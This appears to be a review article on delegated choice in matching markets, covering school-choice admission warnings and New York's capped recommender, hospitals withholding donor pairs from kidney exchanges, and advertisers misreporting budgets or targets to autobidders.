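### Warnings in Chile and New Haven

Chile's education ministry began warning applicants with risky lists in 2017. The calculation works as follows:

1. The software collects the lists that families submitted the previous year. A few days into the season, it switches to the lists that have already arrived this year.
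2. It draws a simulated set of applicants from them at random, gives everyone a lottery number and runs the match. It does this 500 times.
3. The results give the chance of admission at each school for applicants with each kind of priority. From these, the platform works out the risk that a new list will produce no place.
4. If that risk is above 30%, a message appears as soon as the family clicks "submit". It explains that many families want the same schools and suggests adding more, but the family can submit the list unchanged.

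Between 2018 and 2020, about 234,000 applicants, a fifth of the total, submitted a first list above the 30% threshold. Arteaga and colleagues compared applicants just above the threshold with those just below, who were similar but saw no warning. They used the same method in New Haven, Connecticut, which emailed applicants whose lists were risky a week before the deadline and linked to a simulator for trying out other lists.

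| | Chile | New Haven |
|---|---|---|
| Length of list | unlimited | limited |
| Risk that triggers a warning | 30% | 50% |
| Applicants above the threshold | about 234,000 | 740 |
| Share who added a school because of the warning | 21.6% | 13.8% |
| Fall in their risk of going unplaced | 15.5 points (58%) | 23.2 points (42%) |

The Chilean families who responded added 1.6 schools on average, nearly always at the end of the list. Their children also enrolled in schools that did more to raise test scores.

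The warnings seem to have worked because they included information about risk. Text messages the ministry sent in 2016 recommended longer lists without mentioning applicants' own chances, and had no clear effect. In a 2021 trial, a message about risk in general had about half the effect of a personal one. One of the four economists, Christopher Neilson, founded the organisation that ran the warnings with the ministry, so he had a stake in the result. But comparing applicants around a fixed threshold gives researchers less room to interpret results favourably than most study designs do.

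About 57% of the fall in risk came from schools with places to spare, where admitting one child doesn't keep another out. The rest came from schools with more applicants than seats. Warnings don't add seats, so a child who gets into one of these schools takes a place from another. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the same tension when they simulated a minimum list length in New York. Longer lists left fewer students unmatched, but matched students got, on average, a school further down their lists.

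### The problem in New York

A recommendation can send many families to the same schools because, unlike a warning about risk, it tells them where to apply. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) describes an experiment in Chile that gave randomly chosen families information about the quality of nearby schools. In simulations of the match, rising cutoffs took away much of the benefit to low-income families.

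New York City has about 900 high school programmes, and its eighth-graders have been able to list as many as they like since the 2024–25 season. Lee and Son (2023) estimated that poor information makes students considerably worse off, especially Black and Hispanic students. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses one form of this problem, in which students never apply to a stronger programme that they could have got into and that is no farther from home. Black, Hispanic and low-income students are more likely to miss such programmes.

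Working with the city's school system, Chiang and colleagues identified 240 middle schools that sent fewer than 15% of their pupils to high-performing high schools. A high school counted as high-performing if it graduated at least 95% of its students within four years and met standards for college readiness and safety. The 240 middle schools supplied 33.6% of new high school students, but only 11.5% of the students at high-performing schools. Yet more than half of their pupils were almost certain to get into at least one programme that the city could recommend within 45 minutes of home.

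New York City forecasts applicants' chances of admission using a tool it developed with a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Chalkbeat (2024), an education news site, reported the tool's launch. It rates each applicant's chance at each programme as high (at least 99%), medium (from 1% to just under 99%) or low (less than 1%).

Chiang and colleagues used the 2024–25 lists to test emailing each pupil from the 240 schools a list of every strong nearby programme where their chance of admission was high. They assumed that one in five pupils who got an email would put a recommended programme first. In the test, 30% of those pupils were rejected by a programme that had supposedly been almost certain to admit them, because the estimated chances were based on everyone else applying as before.

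Students with only one suitable programme got into it 52% of the time, compared with 91% for students with five or more. Students with a single option often live near each other and have the same option. For 1,304 of them it was Bronx Latin, the only programme in the Bronx that qualified.

### How the recommender spreads students out

The aim is to get as many pupils as possible from the 240 schools into strong programmes nearby. At every recommended programme, a minimum share of the applicants with a high chance of admission must still get in, not counting students who have already won a place they ranked higher. The minimum was 80% in the simulations and 95% in the live version.

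The city can't solve this directly because it doesn't know how families will respond. Chiang and colleagues therefore use last year's data to set a cap on how many students may receive a recommendation for each programme:

1. Each cap starts at the number of students who qualify for a recommendation.
2. The software distributes recommendations to last year's students within the caps.
3. It assumes that a fixed share of them add one recommended programme to the top of their list, and runs deferred acceptance.
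4. It lowers the cap at any programme that admits too few high-chance applicants, and raises the cap where there is room to spare.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no cap changes. With 56 programmes, this takes about a day.
6. When this year's students apply, it distributes their recommendations within these caps.

In steps 2 and 6, the software distributes recommendations to maximise the sum, over all students, of the square root of the number each one gets. Two recommendations add 2 to this sum if they go to two students and 1.41 if they both go to one. So the software gives as many students as possible a first recommendation before it gives anyone a second.

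Chiang and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the best possible result within safe caps, but only under simplifying assumptions. One is that raising the cap at one programme never adds to crowding at another. This is doubtful, since a student who loses a place at the first goes on to apply elsewhere. The working version also relies on random simulations that the proof doesn't strictly cover. For these reasons, the simulated results are better evidence than the proof.

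| Share of students who follow a recommendation | Method | Students who get at least one | Acceptance rate at recommended programmes | Students placed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Recommend everything suitable | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| 20% | Capped and spread out | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |
| 50% | Recommend everything suitable | 11,417 | 45% | 2,589 |
| 50% | Capped and spread out | 6,227 | 80% | 2,515 |

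The caps made the advice much more reliable but had little effect on how many students got a place. When one in five students followed the advice, the capped version placed slightly more of them, and when half followed it, slightly fewer. Chiang and colleagues set the caps and measured the results on the same year's data, which made the test a favourable one.

### The 2025 trial

The live version was much smaller. It covered 15 programmes at 12 schools whose superintendents had agreed to take part, none of them in the Bronx or Staten Island. In autumn 2025 the city emailed recommendations to the parents of 444 students, while another 822 students received only the usual messages. The software also worked out which programmes it would have recommended to the second group, for comparison.

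Of the students who got the emails, 16.4% listed a recommended programme, against 10.5% in the comparison group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The trial also found that 5.6% were placed in a recommended programme, against 3.3%, but this is weaker evidence because only 25 students in one group and 27 in the other were placed in one. The trial found no clear improvement in the graduation rates of the schools where students ended up.

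None of the 25 students who applied to a recommended programme was rejected, compared with one rejection among 28 in the comparison group. This is weak evidence about the caps, because roughly 73 students listing 15 programmes could hardly have crowded those programmes.

The estimated gains differed between groups. The table shows how many percentage points the emails added to the share of students who listed a recommended programme.

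| Group | Gain | Group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income, learning English or in temporary housing | 6.8 | All other students | 1.8 |
| Girls | 7.6 | Boys | 4.2 |
| Black | 7.9 | Hispanic | 3.9 |
| Asian | 7.7 | White | 0.1 |
| Bronx | 12.9 | Brooklyn | 5.3 |
| Manhattan | 3.2 | Queens | −0.2 |

The pattern is roughly what the city would want, but the trial was too small to confirm it. None of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

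### Who loses

When a recommended student takes a seat in a full programme, another applicant misses out. Chiang and colleagues estimated who is affected, using the simulation in which one in five students follow the advice. At the recommended programmes, the average acceptance rate fell from 63.8% to 49.0% for applicants with a medium chance, and from 8.4% to 5.6% for those with a low chance. The constraint protects only applicants with a high chance. An applicant whose chance falls from 64% to 49% is still correctly labelled "medium", so the label doesn't show the drop.

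About 13% of the students who lost a place came from the 240 middle schools. Of all the students who lost a place, about 76% qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, compared with 86% of those who gained one. The recommender therefore mostly moves seats from one group of low-income students to another, slightly poorer one. The students who lose seats have no justified envy, because the students who replace them have higher priority or a better lottery number. They had benefited before because students who outranked them didn't apply.

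Better advice can help only a limited number of students. Chiang and colleagues calculated that if every student followed the recommendations, the 15 programmes could safely take 873 of the 4,982 students who qualified, compared with the 42 they took in 2024–25. Taking more would mean rejecting applicants who had been told their chance was high, or adding seats.

The forecasts also go out of date. The simulator reproduced 98% of the 2024–25 match but only 89% of the next year's. When Chiang and colleagues recalculated the caps after the trial, the caps at 4 of the 15 programmes fell to zero, so with hindsight nobody should have received a recommendation for those programmes.

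### Serving one family or all of them

Under deferred acceptance with unlimited lists, a public tool and a loyal private delegate should both rank the schools a family knows in the family's true order of preference. They may differ in which other schools they suggest.

In the simulation where half the students follow the advice, 5,190 students who qualified for a recommendation got none because the caps had been reached. A private delegate would rightly have told each of them about every suitable programme, since adding one to an unlimited list takes only the time needed to research it. The public tool benefits the system by leaving these programmes out, but it disadvantages the students' families.

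But if every family had such a delegate, the market would look like the rows in which the software recommends everything suitable. With half the students following the advice, more than half of the supposedly safe applications would fail. This most harms families who take "high" to mean safe and stop searching, as many in Chile did. The harm is also greater where lists are short, as in New Haven, because each failed application uses up a space.

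The argument for the public tool is therefore that it keeps its forecasts honest and protects students who have only one good option, not that it fills more seats, since the uncapped advice filled about as many in the simulations. A public tool is also free and has no membership to sell. Its weakness is that officials decide what counts as a good match. New York's criteria were performance, distance and the chance of admission, and the most common reason families gave for ignoring a recommendation was that the programme didn't match the child's interests. Officials may also have other goals that families can't easily detect, such as filling unpopular schools. Advertisers have a similar worry when the platform that runs an auction also supplies the software that bids in it.

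A private delegate could ask what the child likes. This might reduce crowding at popular schools, but only if the delegate learns something about the child. In the model in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), students who know little all want the same school. As more of them learn about the alternatives, their preferences diverge and the popular school becomes easier to get into.

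A private company with many clients would face the same conflict as the city. To spread them across programmes, it would have to decide which clients not to tell about a given programme, and it would have less reason than the city to explain that decision.

It might be better for the city to forecast demand, including the effect of its own recommendations, and publish the results. Private delegates would use those forecasts and leave the choice of schools to the family. New York already shows every applicant their chances, but it doesn't publish the caps.

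### What a family can check

A family can start by checking the forecast's inputs, which NYC Public Schools lists in *Chances of an Offer*: the programme's priorities and number of seats, the student's admissions group and random lottery number, and whether the student is applying for a general or special education seat. An error in the student's group would distort the forecast at every programme that uses admissions groups.

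New York's tool can be wrong. In December 2024, officials found a fault in it hours before applications were due and extended the deadline. The fault affected only two schools, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch* (2024), but families said it could have changed how they ranked other schools too.

An independent website, NYC-SIFT, makes its own estimates from the city's figures, using a method simple enough to follow by hand. In one example, a programme made 560 offers and had 427 applicants in its first admissions group. That left 133 offers for the 368 applicants in the second group, so the cutoff was about 36% of the way into that group. The site's developer flagged suspicious data at ten schools, and the city has confirmed and corrected an error at one of them, Francis Lewis High School.

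Anyone in New York can also check what a recommendation leaves out by comparing the graduation rates and travel times of listed programmes where the chance of admission is high. A family that finds a good programme missing from its email can still add it to its application, which can include any number of programmes.

Families can't see how many others received the same recommendation, or how often applicants with a "high" chance rating got in. In 2025–26, some recommended programmes admitted fewer than 95% of these applicants, although "high" is supposed to mean at least 99%. The city could publish both figures for each programme without revealing anything about an individual child.

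## Hospitals acting for patients in kidney exchange

New York's families got advice and then wrote their own lists, but in kidney exchange a hospital usually decides whether to enter a patient at all. It makes this decision for many patients at once. The hospital is a delegate run by people rather than an AI agent.

### Cycles and chains

Many people with kidney failure know someone who is willing to give them a kidney but can't because their blood or tissue types are incompatible. An exchange lets two such patient–donor pairs swap, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Organs can't be sold, so the exchange works by barter. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, put the number of exchange transplants in the United States at about 800 a year in 2014 and again in 2017, when almost 100,000 people were waiting for a kidney from a deceased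 donor.

In a cycle, each pair's donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. Surgeons do all the operations at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. A cycle of three pairs needs six operating rooms, so cycles rarely include more than three pairs. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a stranger and wants none in return. That patient's donor then gives to the next pair's patient, and so on. Each pair receives a kidney before it gives one, so the operations can be months apart. At the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange, most chains produced four or five transplants, and chains eventually accounted for about 90% of its transplants.

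Each day the Registry's optimisation program considers every transplant that the medical tests and the patients' stated limits allow, and chooses the set of cycles and chains with the highest total weight. No donor gives twice, no patient receives twice, no paired donor gives unless their own patient receives, and no cycle has more than three pairs. The weights favour people who are hard to match, but they mostly decide between sets with the same number of transplants.

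### Why a patient has no reason to hide a donor

Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005), in *Pairwise kidney exchange*, designed a rule for the simplest case, in which only two-way swaps are possible. They were helping to set up an exchange in New England, where surgeons regarded any compatible kidney from a healthy living donor as about as good as any other. A patient therefore cares only about getting one. Transplant centres already used priority lists for organs from deceased donors, so the rule follows a priority order:

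1. Start with every possible set of swaps.
2. Take the patient with the highest priority. If any of the sets gives that patient a kidney, discard the sets that don't. Otherwise, discard nothing.
3. Do the same for the next patient, and continue down the list.

Suppose pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both, and the priority order is 3, 1, 2. Patient 3 comes first, so the program chooses the swap between pairs 2 and 3, and patient 1 gets no transplant.

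With two-way swaps, following priorities doesn't reduce the number of transplants. Every efficient set of swaps treats the same number of patients, so putting one person ahead displaces at most one other. If the exchange also allows three-way cycles, following priorities can lead to fewer transplants. For example, if patient 4 has top priority and can only swap with patient 1, the rule chooses that swap, which treats two people, even if patient 1 could have joined a cycle with patients 2 and 3 that treated three.

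Under the priority rule, patients with several willing donors have the best chance of getting a kidney if they name them all. Suppose a patient names every donor and still gets nothing. The chosen set of swaps then doesn't involve that patient or any of their donors. Hiding a donor would rule out some other sets but not this one, so it would still rank highest by priority and the patient would still get nothing. For the same reason, refusing a compatible kidney can't help.

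Roth and colleagues point out a limit to this result. A family may want a sibling to donate only if a parent can't find a swap, and so name only the parent at first. The rule doesn't remove reasons like this for holding back a donor, but it adds no new ones.

### When the hospital chooses which pairs to enter

Now suppose that hospital A treats patients 1 and 2, and hospital B treats patient 3. *Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Kash and colleagues, 2010) assumes that each hospital wants as many transplants as possible for its own patients, and that it can keep pairs out of the exchange and match them in-house. If A enters both its pairs, the rule matches pair 2 with pair 3, and A gets one transplant. If A withholds both and matches them with each other, it gets two, and patient 3, who had the highest priority, gets none. The exchange's records show no breach of priority, because pairs 1 and 2 never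 appear in them.

The priority rule is strategyproof for patients but not for the hospital that acts for them. Patients 1 and 2 could have achieved the same result by themselves if patient 2 had refused the kidney from pair 3. Patient 1 would have gained, and patient 2 would have lost nothing. The rule isn't group strategyproof, because it rules out gains from one patient acting alone but not from joint moves like this.

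In this example, withholding changes who gets a kidney but not how many people do. In a second example, A treats patients 2 and 3, B treats patients 1 and 4, and the possible swaps are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. If A swaps 2 and 3 in-house, the total also falls, from four transplants to two.

| Who treats whom | Possible swaps | Transplants if A enters its pairs | Transplants if A swaps in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
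| A: 1 and 2; B: 3 | 1–2, 2–3 | 2 (A gets one or two, depending on priority) | 2 (both for A) |
| A: 2 and 3; B: 1 and 4 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 4 (two for each hospital) | 2 (both for A) |

In the four-pair example, A gets two transplants either way, so even a small advantage, such as certainty, is enough to make it prefer the in-house swap. Agarwal and colleagues describe a hospital with two easy-to-match pairs, such as those with a type O donor and a patient of another blood type. O donors can give to patients of any blood type, so most donate directly to their own patient and few reach an exchange, yet O patients can only accept kidneys from O donors. At the Registry, an easy pair has about an 80% chance of a transplant, so the hospital can expect 1.6 transplants from entering both pairs and two from swapping them in-house. The exchange could have used the two pairs to produce almost three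 extra transplants. The in-house swap is therefore better for the hospital's own patients, but a patient at another hospital misses a transplant.

### The number of transplants lost

*Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014) quotes Mike Rees, the director of a kidney exchange called the Alliance for Paired Donation, as saying that competition from in-house matches was "becoming a real problem". Ashlagi and Roth simulated pools in which each hospital had about ten pairs, with blood types and tissue sensitivities like those of American patients. The exchange allowed two- and three-way cycles. The table shows the average number of transplants.

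| Hospitals | All pairs entered | All pairs entered, and no hospital gets fewer than it could arrange alone | Hospitals withhold all the pairs they can match in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 44.8 |
| 12 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.3 |
| 14 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 76.9 |

When hospitals withhold patient-donor pairs from the exchange, they reduce the number of transplants by between 13% and 15%. Guaranteeing each hospital at least as many transplants as it could do alone reduces the total by less than one transplant per pool. Without this guarantee, a hospital does better by withholding pairs even when all the others enter all of theirs, and its advantage grows when they withhold too.

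Agarwal and colleagues combined the records of every American kidney transplant from 2008 to 2014 with those of the three largest exchanges. They found that 62% of exchange transplants took place within one hospital and outside those exchanges. The blood types of donors and patients give evidence that hospitals withheld pairs. The Registry gave 6.5% of its O donors' kidneys to patients who weren't type O, and about half of those patients were highly sensitised, meaning that their immune systems would reject a kidney from almost any donor. In the in-house exchanges outside the three platforms, the share was 22.8%, and hardly any of those patients were highly sensitised.

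To estimate the total loss, they simulated the Registry's daily operations with pools of different sizes. One of them, Itai Ashlagi, had written matching software for several exchanges, so they knew the procedure in detail. At the Registry's size, an exchange produces 0.51 transplants for each donor who joins. The median hospital, with nine donors a year, produces 0.16. Even the largest in-house programme, at Methodist Hospital in San Antonio, produces only 0.42.

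If every hospital matched the Registry's rate, the country would gain about 500 transplants a year. This assumes that hospitals' pools resemble the Registry's and that each hospital runs its in-house exchanges in isolation. Agarwal and colleagues regard 240 transplants, or 30% of the market, as a safe minimum. Their data end in 2014. *Fragmentation of Matching Markets and How Economics Can Help Integrate Them* (2025) still describes several American exchanges operating side by side while hospitals also arrange swaps in-house, but relies on these two studies for evidence.

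### Hospitals' own interests

A hospital that cared only about its patients would withhold the pairs it could match in-house and enter the rest. But only 41% of the hospitals that carried out exchanges used the Registry at all. Small hospitals were the least likely to use it, although they have the fewest chances of finding a match in-house.

Agarwal and colleagues think that the cost of taking part explains much of this. The Registry charged about $10,000 a year plus about $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for extra tests and staff time. These sums are small next to the value of a transplant, which one analysis puts at $1.1 million, but most of that value is longer and healthier lives, and the hospital doesn't receive it. A hospital that earns $50,000 from a transplant and spends $10,000 to enter a pair will treat the expense as a fifth of a transplant's value, when for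 society it is less than a hundredth.

Hospitals of similar size differ widely in how much they use the Registry, so cost can't fully explain their choices. Among the five that performed more than 300 kidney transplants a year, Jackson Memorial in Miami didn't use the Registry, while UCLA and the University of Wisconsin used it for more than three-quarters of their exchanges. Staff at Cornell, another heavy user, said a main reason was the importance of contributing to a national exchange. Patients get most of their advice from their hospital's surgeons and may not know how much their hospital uses the Registry.

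### Strategyproof rules for hospitals

An exchange whose rule ensures that no hospital gains by withholding patients must sometimes arrange fewer transplants than it could. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver show this with an example that Ashlagi and colleagues develop further. Seven patient-donor pairs are numbered in a row, and each can swap kidneys only with its neighbours. Hospital A treats patients 1, 4, 5 and 6, and hospital B treats 2, 3 and 7. At most six patients can get a kidney, so at least one hospital has a patient who does not.

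- If that patient is A's, A can withhold pairs 5 and 6 and swap them in-house. The exchange's best option is then 1–2 and 3–4, and all four of A's patients get kidneys.
- If that patient is B's, B can withhold pairs 2 and 3 and swap them in-house. The exchange's best option is then 4–5 and 6–7, and all three of B's patients get kidneys.

Any rule that always finds the most transplants therefore gives one of the hospitals a reason to withhold. A rule that removes this reason must sometimes arrange fewer transplants than it could. Suppose it leaves out one of A's patients when everybody enters. Then, when only pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 enter, it can carry out only one of the two possible swaps, 1–2 and 3–4. So no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than half of the possible transplants unless it uses a lottery.

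Ashlagi and Roth put the limit with a lottery at seven-eighths. Ashlagi and colleagues put it at three-quarters, but their proof omits the swap 2–3, which a lottery can sometimes choose without rewarding A because neither patient is A's.

The rule that Ashlagi and colleagues propose, Mix-and-Match, works like this:

1. It puts each hospital at random into one of two groups.
2. It rules out swaps between different hospitals in the same group.
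3. Among the sets of swaps that remain, it considers only those that include as many in-house swaps as possible for every hospital, and chooses the one with the most transplants.

The exchange carries out the in-house swaps itself, which removes the obvious reason to withhold pairs, and the random groups remove subtler reasons. The rule is strategyproof for hospitals and on average achieves at least half of the possible transplants. But in the four-pair example it chooses 2–3 and leaves patients 1 and 4 without a kidney, so the honest hospital gets the same result as the one that withheld. *Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* (2015) relaxes strategyproofness and studies rules under which a hospital can gain only a tiny amount by withholding pairs.

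### Rewarding hospitals for easy pairs

These limits describe the worst cases, and Ashlagi and Roth's simulations suggest that large pools do much better. A rule can therefore aim to make honesty nearly the best policy for a hospital in a typical pool, if the other hospitals are honest too. Guaranteeing each hospital as many transplants as it could arrange alone isn't quite enough, because a hospital can still gain by holding an easy-to-match pair in reserve.

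Suppose there are three easy pairs, each with a type O donor and a type A patient, and six hard pairs, each with a type O patient and a type A donor. Each easy pair can swap with one hard pair, so three hard pairs will go unmatched. One hospital has one easy pair and two hard ones, and each of the other pairs belongs to a different hospital.

| What happens | Expected transplants for the hospital |
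|---|---|
| It enters all three pairs. One of its hard pairs has a guaranteed place, and a draw among the five remaining hard pairs fills the other two places | 2.40 |
| It enters only its hard pairs, in a draw for two places, and keeps its easy pair to swap with a loser | 2.53 |
| It enters all three pairs under Ashlagi and Roth's "bonus" lottery | 2.60 |

In the bonus lottery, the hospital's first hard pair is guaranteed a place, but the hospital keeps both hard pairs' tickets in the remaining draw. If either ticket wins, the second hard pair gets a place too. The extra ticket rewards the hospital for entering the easy pair.

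Holding back the easy pair also puts its patient at risk. There is a one in fifteen chance that both hard pairs win the draw, which leaves the easy pair with nobody at the hospital to swap with, although entering the pair in the exchange would have secured a transplant. Under a plain guarantee, the hospital would help its patients as a group by risking one patient's transplant, and that patient might not agree.

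Ashlagi and Roth prove that in large pools their full mechanism makes entering every pair nearly the best strategy, and that it loses only about 1% of transplants. In their simulations, hospitals never gained by withholding pairs. Their model leaves out chains and covers one pool at one moment, whereas patients join real exchanges throughout the year. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest a running points account that rewards a hospital according to how many extra transplants each of its entries makes possible. They compared this with the present reward, which is the chance that the entry leads to a transplant for the hospital.

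| Entry | Chance of a transplant now | Extra transplants it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic type O donor | 0.93 | 1.74 |
| Easy pair, patient with low sensitivity | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Hard pair, patient with low sensitivity | 0.36 | 0.05 |

A hospital would lose one point for each of its patients who gets a kidney. When one of its entries leads to a transplant, it would earn points equal to the extra transplants divided by the chance of a match. An easy pair would earn about 1.7 points and use one, leaving the hospital 0.7 ahead, while a hard pair would leave it almost 0.9 behind. A hospital whose balance fell too low would have to wait. The hospital with two easy pairs could now expect 1.6 transplants plus points worth roughly another 1.1, which is more than the two transplants it could get in-house. An entry that never led to a transplant would earn nothing, so a hospital couldn't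 collect points by registering hopeless cases.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that points would add between 55 and 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond, compared with a total loss of at least 240. An exchange doesn't produce enough transplants to compensate hospitals for all their costs, so Agarwal and colleagues also want insurers to cover those costs. The Registry began trying out a more elaborate reward system after 2014, though apparently not one based on extra transplants.

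Britain, Canada and the Netherlands instead require hospitals to take part in a single national exchange. Ashlagi and Roth doubt that this would work easily among independent American hospitals. A hospital could enter every pair but set the acceptable travel distance to zero, so that only in-house swaps were possible. A ban on in-house swaps could reduce the number of transplants, because a hospital that found the national exchange too expensive might stop arranging swaps. Forcing all the exchanges to merge would add little, since two exchanges of twice the Registry's size would be almost as productive as one that served the whole country.

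### Whether this applies to software

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an AI agent that acts for a patient or a hospital in kidney exchange. When economists write about "agents" here, they usually mean hospitals. Researchers have given AI other jobs in transplantation:

- For *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers asked language models which of two patients should get the only available kidney, so the models allocated organs and didn't represent anyone.
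- *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests automated rules for routing kidneys from deceased donors, including when to depart from the waiting list.
- *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) urges designers of learned allocation policies to consider incentives, and points to withholding in kidney exchange as a precedent.

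We can learn little from the hospital evidence about an agent with one client. Such an agent has no second pair to swap with its client's, so under the two-way priority rule it should name every donor and accept every compatible kidney, as the patient should.

An agent that chose which pairs a hospital entered would face the same incentives as the hospital's staff and would probably be better at exploiting them. A hospital can gain more by withholding patients as it gets better at finding swaps among them. Methodist Hospital once ran its in-house matching from a Microsoft Access database and later adopted specialised software. Software could check every day for opportunities like the one in the seven-pair example, which a busy coordinator might never notice.

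Software could also remove some of the reasons hospitals stay out of the exchange by preparing registrations and collecting test results, which might matter most to small hospitals. An agent could follow an instruction to choose the plan that helped other hospitals' patients whenever its own hospital's patients would do equally well either way. In the four-pair example, it would enter pairs 2 and 3. The instruction would have no effect if the exchange's swaps failed more often than in-house ones, because the two plans would no longer be equally good for the hospital's patients.

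Hospitals can perform transplants outside the mechanism, an option most delegates lack. For example, a company that advises many applicants to the same schools has no seats to give them. It could gain only by coordinating their lists, which is a different kind of manipulation.

Withholding is hard to prove because exchanges see only the pairs that hospitals enter. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't see the other pairs either, and had to infer withholding from completed transplants. If software decided which pairs to enter, a hospital could log every pair considered and the reason for holding any back, and an outside auditor could compare that log with the exchange's records.

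## Autobidders acting for advertisers

Hospital staff make the decisions in kidney exchange, but online advertisers usually delegate to software. A search engine auctions the advertising slots beside its results each time somebody searches for a product, which creates too many auctions for anyone to bid sensibly by hand. Advertisers therefore give a goal to an autobidder, which bids for them. Autobidders are prediction and optimisation programs, not language models. Most of what we know about their incentives comes from mathematical models, though one experiment had language models do the bidding.

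### How an autobidder chooses its bids

An advertiser can set a budget, such as $1,000 a day, and ask the autobidder for as many sales as possible within that budget. It can also set a target cost per sale, such as $10, and ask for as many sales as possible at that average cost or less.

The autobidder first estimates how many sales each search will bring on average. According to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, its system bases this estimate on signals such as the searcher's location, device and browser, the time of day and the exact words of the search.

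Choosing bids is fairly simple in a second-price auction. The highest rival bid sets the price, which the autobidder can't change, so it should buy the cheapest sales first. Suppose one search should bring 2 sales and costs $2, another should bring 1 sale and costs $2, and a third should bring 1 sale and costs $5. An autobidder that offers $3 per expected sale bids $6, $3 and $3. It wins the first two searches for $4 in total and loses the third. To meet a budget or target, it only has to raise or lower the $3 figure. Economists call this uniform bidding, because each bid is the same multiple of the search's value. A 2019 proof shows that uniform bidding falls short of the best possible bids by at most the value of two searches.

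Automated bidding is now the norm. Google reported in spring 2021 that more than 80% of its advertisers used it. eMarketer's *AI-powered ad spend will hit $57 billion in 2026* (2026) gives a much lower share, 12% of American advertising, but uses a narrower measure. The forecast comes from the research firm Madison and Wall, whose *How AI-Powered Advertising Totals $142 Billion By 2030* counts only systems that also choose the audience and placement once the advertiser has supplied goals and constraints.

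These fuller systems are growing quickly. Digiday (2026) reports that about 30% of Google's search spending goes through two of them, AI Max and Performance Max. Meta expects its equivalent, Advantage+, to reach an annual rate of $75 billion in 2026, up from $60 billion in 2025. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, so at that rate Advantage+ would account for nearly 30% of its revenue.

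### How an honest target can win fewer sales

The second-price auction is strategyproof for bidders who place their own bids and maximize profit. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) asked whether honesty is still the best strategy for advertisers who report only a budget or a target to an autobidder.

In one model, advertisers first report their constraints to autobidders, which then bid until they reach an equilibrium. At that point, no autobidder can win more for its client by changing its bids without breaking the client's constraint. Each advertiser wants as many sales as possible and doesn't mind what it pays, provided its constraint holds. An auction is autobidding incentive compatible if no advertiser can gain by reporting a false constraint, whichever equilibrium follows.

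The second-price auction fails this test, as an example with two advertisers and three searches proves. In the example, the advertisers, North and South, both sell shoes. The table shows how many sales each search would bring each of them.

| | Boots | Sandals | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| South | 10 | 13 | 100 |

South's target is $0.70 per sale. North is willing to pay $0.60, and can either report that or claim that its limit is $0.40.

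| | North reports $0.60 (the truth) | North reports $0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| North's bid per expected sale | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| South's bid per expected sale | $2.38 | $1.20 |
| North wins | boots | boots and sandals |
| North's sales | 40 | 70 |
| North pays (most its report allows) | $23.80 ($24.00) | $27.60 ($28.00) |
| South's sales | 113 | 100 |
| South pays (most its report allows) | $50.00 ($79.10) | $32.00 ($70.00) |

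Both columns are equilibria. In the honest column, North would have to pay $54.74 to win sandals as well, but its target allows only $42. South would have to pay $90 to add boots, but its target allows only $86.10.

North gains 30 sales by claiming that it will pay less. This works because a losing bid is free in a second-price auction. In the honest equilibrium, South bids $23.80 for boots and loses. South pays nothing, but its bid sets North's price and uses up almost everything North may spend. With a reported target of $0.40, North could pay only $16 for boots, so it couldn't win them at that price. If North's bids stayed the same, South would then win all three searches and break its own target. South therefore has to bid less, and at the lower prices North can afford sandals too.

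### First-price auctions

Uniform bidding is wasteful in a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid. Suppose two searches would each bring 10 sales, and the best rival bids are $8 and $1. A uniform bidder has to bid the same for both, so winning both costs about $16. An autobidder that sets each bid separately pays about $9.

An autobidder with this freedom bids just enough to beat its rivals where it wants to win, so it pays roughly the highest rival bid, as it would in a second-price auction. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that first-price and second-price auctions lead to the same allocation and payments when each search is tiny compared with the whole market, so advertisers can sometimes gain by misreporting in either one. In their first-price example with two advertisers, the same budgets can lead to three equilibria, and in one of them an advertiser would win more by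 reporting a smaller budget. The same problem arises in other auctions where a profit-seeking bidder should bid honestly, provided that they always sell, treat bidders alike and allocate the same way when every bid is multiplied by the same number.

The exception is a first-price auction in which every autobidder must bid uniformly. It has only one equilibrium, in which bids are as high as the constraints allow. If North reports a larger budget, the old bids are still affordable, so no bid falls. The other advertisers had already spent as much as they could, and prices have not fallen, so none of them can win more. Only North can gain, so it has no reason to understate its budget.

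That result depends on advertisers accepting wasteful bids. An advertiser could avoid some of the waste by splitting its advertising into separate campaigns with different budgets, one for the $8 search and one for the $1 search. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is a serious weakness because the rule replaces one reason to misreport with another.

They also find conditions under which two advertisers should both be honest in either auction. Roughly, the two must value the same searches highly. North and South don't, since South gets most of its sales from trainers and North gets its fewest from them. They suggest that advertisers gain less from misreporting when competition is strong for every search.

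### Two weaker tests

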